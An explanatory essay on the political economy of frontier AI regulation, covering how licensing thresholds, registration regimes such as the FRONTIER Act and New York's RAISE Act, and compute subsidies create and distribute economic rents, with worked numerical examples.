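# The political economy of licences and subsidies for frontier AI training

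## Rents, licences and subsidies: the basic ideas and the rules now in force

Several governments now set special rules for frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, though each law defines them in its own way. Some governments also help pay for the computers used in training. These measures usually have a public purpose, such as preventing serious harm or keeping an industry at home. But they also create financial benefits that firms will spend money to get, such as a subsidised data centre or a permit that a rival lacks. No government yet runs a general licence to train frontier models, so much of the argument about licences has to rely on economic theory and on weaker rules already in force.

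### Two laboratories and one permit

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each train the same model for $2 billion. This includes $1.8 billion for chips, power and staff, and $0.2 billion that investors could have earned elsewhere at the same risk. If both sell the model, competition pushes each laboratory's revenue down to about $2 billion. If the government then requires a permit to train and gives one to A alone, customers have no other seller and A's revenue rises to $3 billion.

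A would have trained the model for $2 billion. The extra $1 billion is an **economic rent**, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm or resource in its present use. A's accountants would report a profit of $1.2 billion, but $0.2 billion of that is the ordinary profit needed to keep investors from withdrawing their money. Losing the other $1 billion would not change what A does.

Permits are only one source of income above cost. If no permit were required and A discovered a training method that cut its cost to $1.2 billion while B still paid $2 billion, A would keep the difference until B worked out the method. Economists call this temporary return a quasi-rent and view it more favourably than income from a permit, because the prospect of earning it gives firms a reason to fund research. Imitation eventually removes a quasi-rent but not the income from a permit, because B could know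 everything A knows and still be forbidden to train.

A leading laboratory can also earn a scarcity rent without government help. It may own the only available site with enough electricity, or employ most of the few people who have managed a very large training run. Nobody can quickly produce more of either, so the laboratory collects a premium, as the owner of unusually fertile land does. Outsiders see only a firm's total rent, which makes it hard to tell how much of it came from policy. If A would have earned $0.3 billion above its costs simply by being ahead, the permit accounts for only $0.7 billion of its $1 billion rent.

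A **compute subsidy** is public support that lowers a developer's cost of chips, data centres, power or cloud time, and this saving can be a rent. Suppose the treasury pays $0.5 billion of A's bill. If A would have trained the model anyway, the whole payment is rent. If A expected revenue of only $1.5 billion and would otherwise have stayed out, the payment is just enough for the project to go ahead, and A earns no rent. The payment is the same in both cases, and A has an incentive to claim that it would have stayed out.

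### When a rent is worth fighting over

A rent is **contestable** if political effort can still change who receives it or how large it is. If A's permit lapses after five years and an official decides whether to renew it, B can lobby for a permit of its own, and A can lobby for a rule that keeps B out. If the government had instead awarded the permit permanently by lottery, under a law that nobody could amend, A would receive the same rent, but neither firm would have anything to lobby for. Few real rents are that secure, and even a scarcity rent with no political origin becomes contestable when a legislature proposes to tax it.

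The phrase is easily confused with "contestable market", a term from industrial economics for a market that rivals can enter and leave so cheaply that even a lone seller must price as though it had competitors. A seller in a perfectly contestable market earns no rent, which is nearly the opposite of a permit rent, which exists because the law keeps some potential sellers out.

**Rent-seeking** is spending resources to obtain or keep a rent rather than to produce something of value. The economist Gordon Tullock set out the idea in 1967, and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. Lobbying is the obvious form, but firms can also seek rents through investment. In one of Krueger's cases, India allocated licences for imported materials in proportion to each firm's production capacity, which gave firms a reason to build plant they did not need. A government that allocated training permits in proportion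 to the chips each firm owned could expect firms to buy chips they did not need. Some lobbying is not rent-seeking. An engineer who explains to a legislator that a proposed test will miss the danger it is meant to catch improves the rule, whoever employs her. A single visit may include both rent-seeking and useful advice, which makes rent-seeking hard to measure from records of lobbying expenditure.

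### Counting training compute

Most of the rules begin with a number. **Training compute** is the total quantity of arithmetic that computers perform in training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second, confusingly similar in print, measures the speed of a chip.) For the neural networks now in use, a standard approximation is

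C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, and four more to work out how each parameter should change. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the line of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and below the line of 10²⁶ that California and New York chose.

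Another way to count the operations in a training run is to multiply the number of chips by their sustained speed and the length of the run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

New York counts the computing power used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or material modification that the developer applies, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A model that finishes its first training just below the threshold can therefore cross it later.

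Legislators like to set thresholds in compute because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model to test. But compute measures an input to training rather than the resulting capability. As methods improve, a smaller run yields the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually corresponds to greater capability.

### From disclosure to licence

A **licensing threshold** is the amount of training compute, revenue, spending or capability above which a developer needs permission or bears special duties. These requirements can take four forms, each leaving the developer with less control than the one before. Under disclosure, the developer publishes its safety practices and reports its accidents. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows the practices it published. In a pre-release review, officials examine a model before its general release but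 cannot block it. Under a licence in the strict sense, the developer needs permission, which officials can refuse.

An order to take a model off the market after release can hurt a developer as badly as the refusal of a licence. But the developer can keep selling the model while officials decide whether to recall it, whereas it has to wait while they decide whether to grant a licence.

The American state laws are on the lower rungs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act shortens the reporting time to 72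 hours and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers file a statement and carry on without the office deciding whether they should be training models, so registration is not a licence, though it resembles one. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the other two laws but adds independent audits of compliance, which puts it one rung higher.

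The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Much of the accord had yet to be carried out in early December. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

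Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary pre-release review in the United States. Under the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, from classified tests of cyber capability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners". This is narrower than the 30-day review before any public release that Semafor described at the time. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much institutional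 machinery it builds. A later government that wanted a licence would already have the tests and the threshold.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest compulsory powers of the six regimes. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and on the Act's timetable the European Commission gained its power to fine providers a year later. Providers don't need permission to train or release a model, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides. A firm that wins the argument avoids compliance costs that its rivals still bear, so the Act itself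 creates a small advantage for firms to compete over.

| Regime and status, December 2026 | Trigger | Main duty | Rung | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Disclosure | None |
| New York RAISE Act: enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Publish a framework; register; report incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure | None; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
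| Illinois SB 315: enacted, starts at the beginning of 2027 | Frontier developers | Duties like California's, plus independent audits | Audit | None |
| White House Accord: signed, being carried out | Signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Audit, voluntary | None |
| Executive Order 14409: in effect | Cyber capability on classified tests | Offer the government early access | Pre-release review, voluntary | None; the order disclaims any licence |
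| EU AI Act: in force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate, mitigate, report, secure | Disclosure and evaluation, compulsory | None beforehand; restriction or recall afterwards |

The current rules can create rents, even though the last column might suggest otherwise. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how frontier models would be handled. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the resulting rules were secret. Their complaint makes economic sense, because firms that know what their models will face can prepare, while firms that were not at the meeting have to guess. The June order also provides for developers and officials to choose together which partners get early access to a powerful model. If a security company gets a model that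 finds software flaws a few weeks before its competitors, it can sell a service they can't yet offer, so early access can create a rent without any official refusing a licence.

The accord could have the same effect more slowly. Its signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to meet and set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, six incumbents will have helped to write the rule that later entrants must meet.

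Compliance costs are a more doubtful source of advantage. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fixed costs do weigh more on small firms, but California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which shifts the burden towards large ones. All these advantages are inferred from the terms of the rules, and they are probably small compared with what a true licence would confer.

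The rules are also unsettled, so it is not yet clear who will profit from them. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and although Democrats won both houses in November, the form of their legislation is still uncertain (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in an emergency, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

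Four questions then need answers. The first is where the rent comes from, and how large it is, when a government sets a threshold or pays for compute. The second is who competes for it. Officials can take part too, by demanding payments or concessions in return for permission (rent extraction). The third is how much of the rent's value the contestants use up in competing for it, a share economists call rent dissipation. The fourth is what happens to the regime's safety value, the reduction in expected harm compared with having no such regime. This matters because a regime that enriches a few firms may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

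## How a licensing threshold creates a rent

A common objection to licensing is that it protects the firms it is meant to restrain. The argument assumes that compliance has a large fixed cost, one that does not grow with sales, and that entrants have to pay it. It also assumes that fewer firms therefore enter, which lets incumbents raise prices or win a larger share of the market, and that incumbents keep the gain. If all this is right, incumbents have a reason to support a stricter rule than safety requires. But smaller entrants do not have to pay the cost of duties from which a law exempts them, and several American rules exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties. Whether reduced entry lets incumbents raise prices or gain market share also depends on how laboratories compete.

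### Testing the premises

Suppose a licence costs each holder $50 million a year in safety tests, security and outside audits. No such licence exists, so the figure is illustrative. That is 0.25% of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion and 25% for one earning $200 million. Much of the cost is fixed, since a safety plan takes about as much work to write for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. Other costs grow with the firm, because more models require more testing and more users bring more incidents to investigate. The gap between the two firms' costs as a share of revenue is therefore less than a hundredfold.

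Revenue is also a poor measure of what an entrant can afford. A start-up that earns $200 million and trains a $2 billion model is spending its investors' money, and compliance adds only $50 million, or 2.5%, to the cost. Investors willing to risk $2 billion will rarely refuse to cover that. The price of chips and power probably keeps many more firms out of the frontier than compliance would. The fixed cost matters more to a developer that spends $100 million on training, because it raises that developer's costs by half, but a high threshold would normally exempt a developer of that size.

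Exemptions determine whether entrants have to pay at all. If the government exempts every firm with annual revenue below $500 million, the firm earning $20 billion still spends 0.25% of its revenue on compliance, while its smaller rival spends nothing. The rule then favours the rival, at least until it nears the threshold. Suppose the rival keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit. With revenue just below $500 million, it makes a profit of almost $100 million. Once it crosses the threshold, compliance costs cut its profit to about $50 million, and its revenue must reach $750 million before its profit returns to $100 million.

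Economists call such a jump a notch. A firm growing slowly through that range has reason to hold back a product, or to sell itself to an incumbent that already has a compliance department and can cover another model at little extra cost. A firm that expects to triple its sales within a year has little reason to wait. Legislators can reduce the notch by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

The effect of fewer entrants on prices depends on the kind of competition that remains. In the model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. If all the firms have the same costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each firm's profit is

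K / (n + 1)²

where n is the number of firms and K measures the size of the market. Take K as $36 billion a year. Five laboratories then earn $1 billion each above their costs. A licence that keeps out two of them raises the profit of each survivor to $2.25 billion.

AI laboratories may compete more fiercely than that. If customers see two models as interchangeable and buy the cheaper one, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, and they gain nothing from shutting out more sellers. Laboratories A and B competed this way before the government gave A the only permit. Free models also limit the rent. A customer who can download a nearly equal model for free won't pay much more for a licensed laboratory's model, unless the law covers the free model too.

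Incumbents pay for compliance too, so they gain only if the rule removes rivals or holds them back. In the five-firm example, the exit of two rivals is worth $1.25 billion a year to each survivor. A $50 million licence would pay for itself if it had a 4% chance of causing that exit, which helps explain why an incumbent might accept a costly rule. But the incumbent may not keep the $1.25 billion, because engineers with rare skills can demand higher pay and chip makers can raise their prices.

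Once the government has granted the licence, the original shareholders can sell their shares at a price that includes its value. The buyers then earn only an ordinary return, but they would lose money if the government abolished the licence, so they will defend it as hard as the original owners would have. Tullock called this a "transitional gains trap" in 1975.

### Four sources of rent

Unequal compliance costs are only one source of rent. They give some developers an advantage by raising their rivals' costs or driving rivals out of the market, and a government can reduce that advantage by exempting small developers or paying for their tests.

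A cap on the number of licences creates a rent even if compliance costs nothing. In the Cournot example, with three licences and five capable laboratories, a licence is worth $2.25 billion a year to a laboratory that would otherwise earn nothing. A government could collect much of this rent by auctioning the licences. An agency with wide discretion to refuse applications can also impose a cap gradually, without announcing a number.

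Approval delays help incumbents because better models soon overtake a frontier model. Suppose a new model can earn $100 million a month for ten months before another replaces it. A three-month wait for approval costs its developer $300 million, six times the annual cost of compliance. An incumbent has to wait too, but it can keep selling the model officials approved last year, while an entrant has nothing to sell.

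The risk of refusal adds to this cost if officials decide after training. An entrant that has spent $2 billion and faces a 10% chance of refusal expects to lose $200 million. An incumbent that has spent the same amount expects to lose $40 million if its record lowers the chance to 2%. A decision before training would spare both firms most of that risk, but officials would then have no finished model to examine.

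A shortage of approved assessors can create a queue even if officials never refuse anyone a licence. Suppose a law requires every developer to hire an assessor, and the government has approved three, each able to serve two developers. A seventh developer has to outbid one of the other six. Most of the rent goes to the assessors, who can charge more. A developer gets some of the rent only if it has reserved an assessor's time and its rivals cannot find another assessor.

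Such a shortage is likely at first. An advocate from Fathom, the group that developed the idea of licensed AI assessors, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that only a few independent laboratories do this work and that the science falls far short of what oversight needs. Fathom has an interest in the idea's success, but there are other reasons to expect a shortage. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for frontier developers, and strict independence rules may exclude them. At the December panel that Keith reported, Matt Schruers argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Until they do, officials can't easily judge who is qualified to do one.

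### Choosing what to measure

Every threshold leaves some firms out, and the choice of measure determines which firms gain.

| Trigger | Whom it favours | How a developer can avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with efficient methods | Train smaller models and give them more computing time in use | Cheaper chips bring in ordinary firms, while better methods let capable models stay below the line |
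| Revenue | Laboratories with rich investors and few sales | Delay charging, or sell through an independent partner | Inflation and market growth bring in more firms |
| Spending | Firms that copy the leaders cheaply | Divide the work among independent firms, or classify spending differently | Rising costs bring in more firms, while cheap imitation goes unregulated |
| Capability | Developers that test late or badly | Avoid looking for dangerous abilities | Tests become obsolete as models change |

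Compute is the easiest of these to state as a number, but it is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, asked whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a failed run. They added that if models keep learning after release, legislators must also decide whether everyday use counts as training. Developers have an incentive to choose the answers that keep them below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate training practices in detail, which would burden both sides without a matching gain in safety.

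A developer can also avoid a rule by moving computation to a stage the rule doesn't count. Suppose a developer plans 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 0.3 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pretraining would not cover this developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), like New York's law, counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds its threshold. The developer could still stay under the threshold by cutting reinforcement learning to 0.1 × 10²⁶ and running the finished model longer on each question.

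OpenAI's o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, showed in September 2024 how much such methods could achieve. It performed better with more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan thought its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

They pointed out that a capability trigger, though it seems to aim at the danger directly, would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models. Such a trigger would also be hard to apply to a training licence, because a model's abilities are most uncertain during training.

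They propose regulating the firm instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. A law that covers the firm can also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. They compare this with finance, where a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

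The main weakness of the proposal is that a developer's spending does not always reflect how dangerous its models are. A small team that copies a leader's methods might reach the same capability for much less than $1 billion, and the exemption would then both leave it unsupervised and give it a cost advantage. An entity rule would cover o1-mini because OpenAI made it, but not an identical model from a small firm. Reported spending also depends on accounting, especially in a conglomerate that can assign the same engineers to AI or to another product.

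Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that a spending trigger would need changes, but expected it to need fewer than a compute trigger. That is reasonable, although spending thresholds can also become outdated quickly. A year later, the upper spending threshold in the FRONTIER Act was $10 billion over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year.

These problems are a reason to combine triggers, as California and New York do with compute and revenue, rather than rely on one. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, had the same structure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A combined test spares more small firms, but it also gives developers more ways to stay outside the law, because falling below any one threshold exempts them.

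### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Early American proposals went further than the laws that followed. In September 2023, four months after OpenAI's chief executive recommended a licensing agency to the Senate, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for one. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on condition that they managed risks, tested models before release and reported incidents. The framework set no compute threshold, so the value of a licence would have depended heavily on which models the new body covered and how often it refused applications.

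In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators outlined a more precise scheme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence before release, and officials could have let lower-risk models circulate freely while restricting riskier ones to vetted customers. Models already on sale were probably below the threshold, so their owners could have kept earning from them while new models waited for approval.

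California's SB 1047, also of 2024, would have made developers submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but it would not have required them to get permission. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, the bill's original threshold was 10²⁶ operations alone, and critics objected that it would cover more and more firms as computing prices fell. The legislature added a second condition, a computing cost of at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill that September.

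Congress adopted neither of the Senate frameworks. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such testing could produce the rent from delay even without a formal licence.

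### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies on disclosure, outside assessment and emergency orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill has three tiers of duties, and its financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
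| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

This tiered structure largely reverses the advantage that large developers have in the simple fixed-cost argument. If the top tier's duties cost $50 million a year, a developer just above its spending line would pay about 1.5% of its average annual AI budget, and everyone below would pay less or nothing. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the aim was to let smaller developers build technology without needless paperwork.

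The licensing threshold has already moved in some developers' favour. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft that required audits by licensed auditors every six months for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). By July, the bill required licensed assessors only for the top tier. A developer with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would have needed one under the draft but not under the bill, because $3 billion over 36 months is too little to place it in that tier.

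Because a developer must meet both financial tests, a laboratory could spend $20 billion over three years, sell almost nothing and remain in the lowest tier. The 36-month period also favours fast-growing developers. One that spent $1 billion, $2 billion and then $6 billion in successive years would still fall short of the top tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, which includes planned spending, would cover it sooner.

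Splitting the company is harder, because the text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts affiliates together. Its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", so a developer might argue that a subsidiary it owns directly is not covered, though Congress could easily correct the wording. Two independent firms could also divide the work, with one paying for training and the other collecting the sales revenue. Any fee the seller paid the trainer would count as the trainer's revenue, which limits this approach.

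Officials may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. They must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms and chips. But if those improvements made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, officials could not extend the rules to cover it. A developer just above a threshold can lobby officials to raise it, but only Congress can lower it to include developers below.

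As in New York, registration is weaker than a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to train, release or operate a frontier model, but the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a complete statement. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a firm that has spent at least $1 billion.

The bill does create true licences for assessors. An **independent verification organisation** is a private assessor that the government licenses to judge developers' safety practices. To qualify, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Commerce Department must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. It must also revoke it if models the assessor verified prove inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified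 the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. These conditions could deter applicants, but the bill also makes the work more attractive by letting assessors subcontract specialised tasks and giving them immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

The timetable could favour existing developers. Those already in the top tier have a year to hire an assessor, starting when the government licenses the first one that can take on a client. A developer that grows into the tier later may have only 90 days. If its rivals have booked the available assessors, it could face fines of up to $1 million a day even if it has done nothing unsafe. It could still train and sell its models, because the bill does not require an assessor's approval for either.

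The bill would give Congress some warning of such a shortage. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would study the assessor market every year. It would count the licensed assessors, judge whether they could meet demand, and look for barriers to entry and threats to their independence. But the office could only make recommendations, and its first report would be due only six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, when there might be few assessors to study.

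The emergency powers are the part of the bill closest to a power to refuse permission. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order could last another 90 days and be renewed. In the earlier example of a model earning $100 million a month, the developer would lose about $450 million in revenue over a 135-day suspension, and rivals would win some of that business. Rivals would therefore have a commercial reason to urge the secretary to act, even if the danger was real. The developer could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

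The bill's final form is uncertain. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues, who cited Politico. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which also reported that the full text had not appeared. Under that outline, a developer could have to meet a federal rule and several stricter state ones, and would then pay some of the fixed costs more than once.

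The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. This would give assessors more to examine, which could lengthen any queue unless more assessors qualified. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January unless it passes within weeks.

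## How a compute subsidy creates a rent

A compute subsidy lowers a developer's costs, usually at taxpayers' expense, whereas a licence raises its income by keeping rivals out, so customers pay higher prices. If every developer receives the same subsidy and they compete hard on price, most of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices, and no developer earns much rent. The rent is larger when a government supports only some developers, or when competition is weak enough for developers to keep the saving.

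| Form of support | Who chooses the recipients | How visible the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit or exemption | Legislators write the conditions, and any firm that meets them can claim | Low: it appears only as missing revenue, and forecasts can be badly wrong |
| Loan guarantee | An agency, usually loan by loan | Very low until a borrower defaults |
| Grant | An agency, from competing applications | High: legislators vote a sum and the agency names the winners |
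| Free or cheap public compute | A panel or agency that shares out machine time | Mixed: budgets show the cost of the machines, but rarely the value of each award |
| Favourable land and power | Local officials, utilities and grid operators | Low: other electricity customers may pay part of it in their bills |

The form of a subsidy affects how firms lobby for it. A firm seeking a grant must persuade an agency to prefer it to other applicants, while a firm seeking a tax credit must persuade legislators to adopt a definition that covers it. Every other firm that fits the definition also benefits. Trade associations are well suited to lobbying for tax credits because their members can share the expense.

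Helping developers get power may involve no public spending. The operator of the main Texas grid told state senators in April 2026 that large users were seeking connections for about 410 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. The governor has since paused approvals for data centres until an audit due in December is complete. With so many applicants waiting, an early connection could be worth more to a developer than a tax break.

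### Paying for what firms would have built anyway

Economists call the new investment that a subsidy causes its **additionality**. Suppose a government offers a 35% tax credit, and firms build $100 billion of plant when they would otherwise have built $80 billion. The treasury pays $35 billion, or $1.75 for each extra dollar of investment. Of that $35 billion, $28 billion goes to plant that firms would have built anyway, and all of it is rent. The other $7 billion goes to the $20 billion of new plant. Some of this is also rent, because a project that needed only a 10% credit to go ahead still gets 35%.

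Officials see the $100 billion but not the $80 billion, so they have to infer what firms would have done without the subsidy. The American tax credit for chip factories, which Congress created in 2022 and raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, shows how uncertain that inference can be. The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* argues that most of the money is a windfall. Spending on the construction of electronics factories had already risen from an annual rate of about $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion by the month the credit became law. Jack Salmon, whose work the paper cites, studied the grants that Congress approved alongside the credit. He found that 65% of the grant money he could trace went to projects announced before the law was signed, and 27% to projects announced before the bill was introduced.

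The 27% figure is the stronger evidence, because firms that announced projects while Congress was debating the bill may have been counting on its support. The Cato Institute, which wants the credit to expire, replies that a firm expecting a credit had reason to wait, since the law excluded earlier spending. But a firm can announce a factory early and spend most of the money later, and a subsidy can make a planned factory larger. Most of the credit is plausibly a windfall, but announcement dates alone cannot prove it.

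### Who ends up with the money

A firm that receives a subsidy may have to give much of it up to its suppliers. When a government helps developers buy chips, they try to buy more, and the price rises unless manufacturers can easily expand. Economists call the final division of the money its **incidence**. In a competitive market, and for a small subsidy, the share that buyers keep is

εs / (εs + εd)

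where εs is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%, and εd is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

If the elasticity of supply (εs) is 0.5, the elasticity of demand (εd) is 1.5, and the government pays 10% of the price of chips and power, developers get 25% of the subsidy and suppliers get 75%. The price developers pay falls by 2.5%, and the price suppliers receive rises by 7.5%. Suppliers then produce 3.75% more (0.5 × 7.5), and developers want to buy 3.75% more (1.5 × 2.5). Under any other division, these two increases would differ, leaving a shortage or a surplus.

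These elasticities are illustrative, and supply becomes more elastic with time. During a severe shortage, when factories are full, εs is close to zero and nearly all the subsidy goes to suppliers. If new factories later raise εs to 3, developers keep two-thirds of the subsidy.

How a subsidy's benefit is divided does not depend on who receives the payment. The chip credit goes to factories, but some of it can reach developers through cheaper chips, which is why the Cato Institute calls it a "backdoor AI subsidy". Politicians do not always treat support for chip factories and data centres alike. Senator Ron Wyden wants to extend the chip credit, but he has also proposed new taxes on data centres and removing some of their tax breaks.

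Suppliers therefore have their own reason to lobby. In May 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other trade groups wrote to Congress asking it to extend the credit (Tech Times, *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit*, 2026). Two months later, another association, SEMI, asked for the credit to cover materials and chip design as well (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). Developers can also gain from this lobbying, because they keep more of any later subsidy if support for suppliers makes it easier for those suppliers to expand.

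The formula does not apply when one supplier has the power to set prices. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models such a case, with one AI provider and two competing firms that adapt its system, such as two makers of legal assistants built on OpenAI's models. The basic quality of the system is fixed, but the firms can improve their products by fine-tuning, which means training the system further on their own data, using the provider's computers. The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished product. The firms then decide how much data to use, and finally set their own prices. Demand is linear in price and quality, while the costs of computing and of preparing data rise with the square of the amount of data. The government pays a fraction of the provider's computing cost for fine-tuning, so the subsidy does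 not cover frontier training.

In this model, the subsidy always raises the provider's profit. The two firms respond only to the provider's prices, so the provider could leave them unchanged and keep the whole subsidy. It will change them only if that earns it more. The firms' profits may fall. Cheaper fine-tuning leads them to use more data, which they must pay to prepare. Their better products then attract more use, and the provider raises its price per use. When computing is expensive enough, these costs exceed the firms' savings on fine-tuning and their gains from extra sales.

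In a numerical example worked from the model's equations, the strength of price competition, the strength of quality competition and the cost of preparing data all equal 1, the cost of computing is 10, and the government pays half of the computing cost. For each dollar of subsidy, the provider gains 56 cents, consumers gain 40 cents and the two firms together lose 8 cents. The remaining 12 cents benefits no one. These values are arbitrary, and if computing cost less than about 2.7, a small subsidy would raise the firms' profits too.

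Qian and colleagues found that consumers always gain, but that their gain exceeds the public cost only if computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. The provider is guaranteed to gain only if it has no competitor. If two providers offered interchangeable models, they would probably have to pass most of the subsidy on.

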